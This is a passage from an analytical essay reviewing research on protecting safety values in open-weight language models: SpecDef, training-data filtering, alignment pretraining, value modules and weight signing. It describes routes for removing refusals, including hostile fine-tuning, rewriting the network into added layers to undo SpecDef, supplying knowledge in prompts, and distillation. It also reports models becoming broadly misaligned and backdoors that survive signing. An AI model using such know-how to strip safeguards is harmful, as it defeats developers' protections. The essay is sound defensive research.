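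Protecting refusals required a larger multiplier. Without SpecDef, hostile fine-tuning made more than 60 per cent of the Llama model's answers harmful after 40 to 293 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α at 10,000, at least one of the three runs at each learning rate collapsed, and with α at a million every run did. In a model with 20 billion weights, the same kind of attack with low-rank updates took 193 to 580 steps without the defence, but with α at 10,000 the model collapsed after about 10 steps. Attacks using three optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature also failed once α was large enough.

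SpecDef hinders harmless training as well as harmful training, whereas SEAM makes only harmful training destructive. Because SpecDef protects everything the model does, good or bad, from ordinary training, a user who wanted to teach the model a new language would face the same obstacle as an attacker. SpecDef therefore doesn't tie a value to the model's abilities. Its theory also covers only training. SpecDef leaves the model's computation unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to prevent someone from changing a value by steering the activations.

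### The cost of undoing it

If the defence doesn't change what the network computes, an attacker can look for another network that computes the same thing and is easier to train. Rosati and colleagues prove that such a network exists and put a limit on how large it has to be. It divides a huge stretch among several layers, so that no single layer has to be very steep. For example, a factor of a million is the product of two factors of a thousand, or of six factors of ten.

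Let *M* be the largest singular value in any of the network's *n* layers. An attacker can reduce it to *M*^(1/*k*) by adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers. If *M* is 10¹², doubling the number of layers reduces it to a million, and quadrupling the number reduces it to a thousand. The attacker's work grows in proportion to *k*, and the defender has to square *M* to force the attacker to double *k*. Squaring *M* takes the defender almost no effort, but the attacker's work still grows only with the logarithm of the defender's multiplier.

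The proof applies to networks made of weight matrices with simple non-linear steps between them, and extending it to transformers takes further technical conditions. A second theorem shows that if the inputs have a limited size and the non-linear steps have limited first and second derivatives, a developer can raise curvature without limit only through the weight matrices. Any defence that relies on extreme curvature is then open to the same response, however the developer creates the curvature. The theorems don't cover defences that work in other ways, such as SEAM's opposed gradients.

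In the experiments, the attack required somewhat more resources than the logarithm suggests. When SpecDef altered a single layer of the Llama model, restoring normal training took one extra layer for an α of 100,000, two for a million and three for a billion. But when it altered nearly every layer of a much smaller model, the attacker had to make the model about 4 times as large for an α of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for 10 million. The remaining stretches were moderate, but they multiplied together from layer to layer. The largest increase in memory and training time that Rosati and colleagues report was from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds per training step.

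A tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle for someone working at home with a large model, but not for a government. Rosati and colleagues conclude that such methods can prevent accidents and discourage attackers with little skill or money, but can't guarantee security. They also concede that SpecDef doesn't hide its added layers, so an attacker who recognised them could reverse the change directly.

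### Knowledge that was never there

All these defences try to keep an attacker away from something the model already contains. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, instead prevented the model from learning it. They removed text related to dangerous biology from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A list of 6,178 technical terms flagged 8 to 9 per cent of the documents, and the stricter of two filters removed all of these. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

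O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test has a serious flaw, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. They therefore excluded the 405 questions, about a third of the total, that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2 per cent and the strictly filtered one 34.7 per cent. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general ability.

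The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't teach the filtered models the subject, though it quickly undid the safeguards in the other models.

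Rosati and colleagues got a much less favourable result when they included the strictly filtered model in their own comparison. The table shows the average number of training steps each model needed to reach 60 per cent on the biology test, at three of the five learning rates they tried. The attacks lasted at most 510 steps.

| Defence | Score before attack | Lowest rate | Second-highest rate | Highest rate |
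|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| Unlearning | 20.4 | 120 | 23 | 20 |
| Representation noising | 32.5 | Not reached | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining | 40.8 | – | Not reached | 126 |
| Unlearning with SpecDef | 20.4 | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |

The filtered model resisted tampering longer than any other defended model that stayed usable. But 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000, and several differences between the two experiments help explain the gap.

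The most important difference between the two studies is what the attacker taught the model. O'Brien and colleagues used scientific papers, from which a model has to extract facts and then apply them to unfamiliar questions. Rosati and colleagues trained on 1,020 questions from the test itself and kept 255 others for scoring. At six questions per step, the filtered model reached 60 per cent after about 756 questions, before it had seen the whole training set once. This quick progress suggests that the model partly learned the style of the test's right and wrong answers. The scoring also included the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone.

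The filtered model in Rosati and colleagues' test must have learned something specific to biology or to that set of questions, because general practice with multiple-choice questions doesn't explain the result. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions about other subjects, its biology score rose by only 2 points.

The learning rate mattered too. At the second-highest rate, the filtered model had reached only 47.6 per cent when the attack ended, and O'Brien and colleagues used a rate between that one and the highest. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay came from filtering, because the comparison lacks the unfiltered version of the same model. Most of the other models in the table are versions of Llama, which had more initial training and may learn faster for that reason.

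Both results may therefore be right. Filtering makes a subject slow to relearn from the literature, while training on well-chosen questions and answers can raise a test score quickly, so the attacker's material is especially important. O'Brien and colleagues note that a full attack with papers took only about 17 hours on two processors, but the documents and questions behind the test had cost more than $200,000 to produce.

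An attacker can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such passages.

### Why ignorance doesn't protect a value

Filtering training data protects a model by leaving out knowledge that an attacker would then have to supply. Honesty is a tendency the model needs to have, so an attacker can remove it by training the model on dishonest answers, which are far easier to write than a virology textbook.

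O'Brien and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training text, but not for propensities, such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They tested this on two models with 1.7 billion weights, one of them trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. That model resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and was considerably easier to mislead with prompts containing examples of bad behaviour. These models were small, but Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a wider range of studies.

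The data left after filtering may also be enough to produce the harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) showed this with small models trained on an invented world of drugs and their effects. A model could learn that a certain drug causes heart failure, which is a useful warning, but it was not supposed to tell anyone which drug to use to cause heart failure. The researchers removed every text that went from a harmful effect to the drug that causes it. After harmless fine-tuning, the model still answered 43.2 per cent of the forbidden questions, because it could reverse the facts it had learned.

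Removing every mention of a harmful effect cut the rate almost to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. Harm and usefulness are entangled in this world because they depend on the same facts. This entanglement offers no protection, because it doesn't make the model any less likely to misuse the knowledge it has. It forces the developer to choose between a model with too much harmful knowledge and one that is much less useful.

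### Values instilled during pretraining

A developer could add good examples to the pretraining data as well as remove bad ones. If Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity is right, values learned this way should be harder to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this.

The researchers trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the training data about AI. About 1 per cent of one model's data consisted of millions of synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well. The researchers then tested the models on thousands of two-option dilemmas, such as whether an AI should make its successor loyal to its developers or to its own aims.

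Adding the documents reduced the rate at which the model chose the bad option from 45 per cent to 9 per cent, and the improvement was just as large on dilemmas that none of the documents had covered. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered the rate only to 31 per cent. The advantage of the added documents remained after the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 9 per cent with the documents and 34 per cent without. Adding the documents lowered scores on seven tests of ability by an average of 2 to 4 points.

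Tice and colleagues report that the values also persisted through harmless further training. But when they attacked all four models by fine-tuning them on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, every model became broadly misaligned. None of the four kinds of pretraining consistently prevented this better than the others. One version of the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs recommended total censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

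Adding the documents only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout. After assistant training, the models made bad choices 15.2 per cent of the time with late addition and 13.2 per cent with documents throughout. If early and repeated exposure made a value harder to remove, we would expect a larger difference. However, these figures measure how strongly the models expressed the value, not how hard it was to remove. A value that supports most of the pretraining data, not just 1 per cent, might also behave differently.

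Li and colleagues tried to build self-monitoring into pretraining. They inserted a short safety verdict after every hundred words or so of training text, and ended the text whenever the verdict was "unsafe". In the invented world of drugs, this cut the rate of forbidden answers after harmless fine-tuning to 2.2 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on legitimate questions. Models with 1.7 billion weights trained this way on real text also resisted hostile fine-tuning much better than a standard model.

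These are among the most encouraging results for values. But Li and colleagues assume the attacker can reach the model only through a company's service, so the company still controls how the model runs. Someone with a downloaded copy could ignore the verdicts or train the model to stop producing them. Other work in this area also focuses on mild threats. For instance, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests how well safety survives accidental damage from fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

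### A separate module for values

The opposite approach is to represent values separately. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Stable Value Alignment* that values are unreliable when they share a model's internal activity with everything else, because each layer changes that activity. Their system adds a small module alongside the language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

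The module converts the model's activity at one layer into a shorter list of numbers, *z*, that represents how acceptable the current text is. A classifier *D* scores *z*, and the gradient of *D* with respect to *z* shows how the text should change to become more acceptable. The module turns this correction into 5 to 10 extra vectors, which the model processes as if they were part of the prompt. The module repeats this for each new token, so it can react when an answer starts to go wrong.

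In tests on four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights, the module generally reduced harmfulness scores by more than 70 per cent while the text stayed fluent. It also distinguished harmful answers from safe ones well in the two largest models.

A module like this makes a value much easier for honest users to find and inspect. A developer can test the classifier by itself, update it without retraining the language model, and check that nobody has altered it. But Chen and colleagues designed the classifier to guide a model that already works without it, so anyone who controls a copy of the system can remove the classifier or replace it with one trained on different values. Keeping the value in a separate module gives up the protection that entanglement might provide.

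### What a resistant representation would need

Let *V*(θ) be how strongly a model with weights θ holds a value, and *A*(θ) its general ability. The strict form of the protection claim is that, for every change Δ,

if *V*(θ + Δ) is low, then *A*(θ + Δ) is also low

For most present chat models, we can tell without an experiment that some change to the weights would remove the refusals and leave most of the ability in place. A chat model usually begins as a pretrained model that has most of the same knowledge and skills but has not yet learned to refuse. Restoring the pretrained weights is therefore one such change. The pretrained model may be worse at following instructions, but teaching that skill takes fairly little training.

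The strict claim holds only if no useful behaviour is possible without the value. The nearest equivalent in the linear memory is exact linear dependence, where protecting some outputs completely determines another. In a network, nearly every task an attacker might want done would have to be impossible without the value. Such tasks are hard to think of. A model may well have to understand what people want in order to be useful, but it could understand this without holding the value, as a swindler does. Writing correct software or solving equations doesn't seem to require even that understanding.

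A realistic developer would therefore aim to make removal expensive rather than impossible. The attacker can choose any route, so the protection *R* can't be greater than the cost of the cheapest:

*R* ≤ min(*C*ₑ, *C*ᵣ, *C*ₛ)

Here *C*ₑ is the cost of editing or steering the model as it stands, *C*ᵣ is the cost of retraining it, and *C*ₛ is the cost of obtaining a substitute with the same abilities. A defence that raises only one of these costs may not increase *R*. For example, SpecDef makes *C*ᵣ very high for the released model but leaves *C*ₛ low, because an attacker can rewrite the network in a form that trains normally.

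Besides rewriting, an attacker could get a substitute through distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) studies distillation as a way to pass safety from one model to others. An attacker would instead try to pass on the abilities without the safety. Rosati and colleagues leave out attackers with the resources for distillation, and they mention distillation as a weakness that their method doesn't address. If another developer releases an equally capable model without the value, the attacker doesn't need to tamper with anything, and no way of representing the value in the original model can prevent that.

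The processor time needed to retrain a model has to be judged against the time needed to build it. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 34 processor-hours, while training each model took about 15,600. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of the original training time, though the processors were not identical. Even if a defence withstood ten times as much fine-tuning, tampering would still take only about one-fiftieth of the processor time needed to start again. Attacks on knowledge may also require considerable spending on good training material. Attacks on values require much less, because the attacker can write the examples or have another model generate them.

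No method has met these conditions for a value. Filtering training data comes closest to making retraining harder, but only for knowledge. SEAM makes a model lose ability when it is trained toward harm, but only along certain training paths.

### Protection outside the representation

Other protections don't depend on how the network stores anything. The most direct is to keep the weights secret, so that an attacker can't compute gradients, edit matrices or run an altered copy. Secrecy doesn't help if the company fine-tunes the model on whatever its customers upload, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the company can test the result before anyone uses it and withdraw a model that fails.

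Casper and colleagues review several arrangements between full secrecy and full release. A developer can keep some layers on its own server and let users run the rest. Attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small, and nobody yet knows how the difficulty grows with its size. This is also slow, because the two parts must communicate for every token. Hardware locking ties a model to certified machines, but it needs specialised equipment. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so a user could run a model without being able to read its weights. It is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and large language models have thousands of times as many.

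Cryptography is more useful for checking whether a copy is genuine. The developer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the weight file, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that a copy is identical to the developer's release. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so this check can catch edits too small for any behavioural test to detect.

If the fingerprint doesn't match, a user with a trusted original can subtract one set of weights from the other. A rank-one edit may alter millions of weights by tiny amounts, but the subtraction reveals every change, and standard matrix calculations reveal the edit's low rank. For copies of unknown origin, Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models share a common ancestor. Spreading a value over many weights does not hide a change from these comparisons.

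Comparing weights shows that someone has changed a model, but not what the change does. Many people fine-tune models for good reasons, and their copies also differ from the original. The size of the difference doesn't reliably show how much the model's behavior has changed, since SpecDef changes some weights greatly but leaves the model's answers the same, while a backdoor may need only a slight change. A user who finds a difference still has to test how the model behaves.

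Signatures and comparisons protect people who want the original model and might otherwise receive an altered one. They can't stop someone from altering a copy and running it privately, which is the case the protection claim is about. They also can't show that the original was sound, because a backdoor planted before the developer signed the file would pass these checks.
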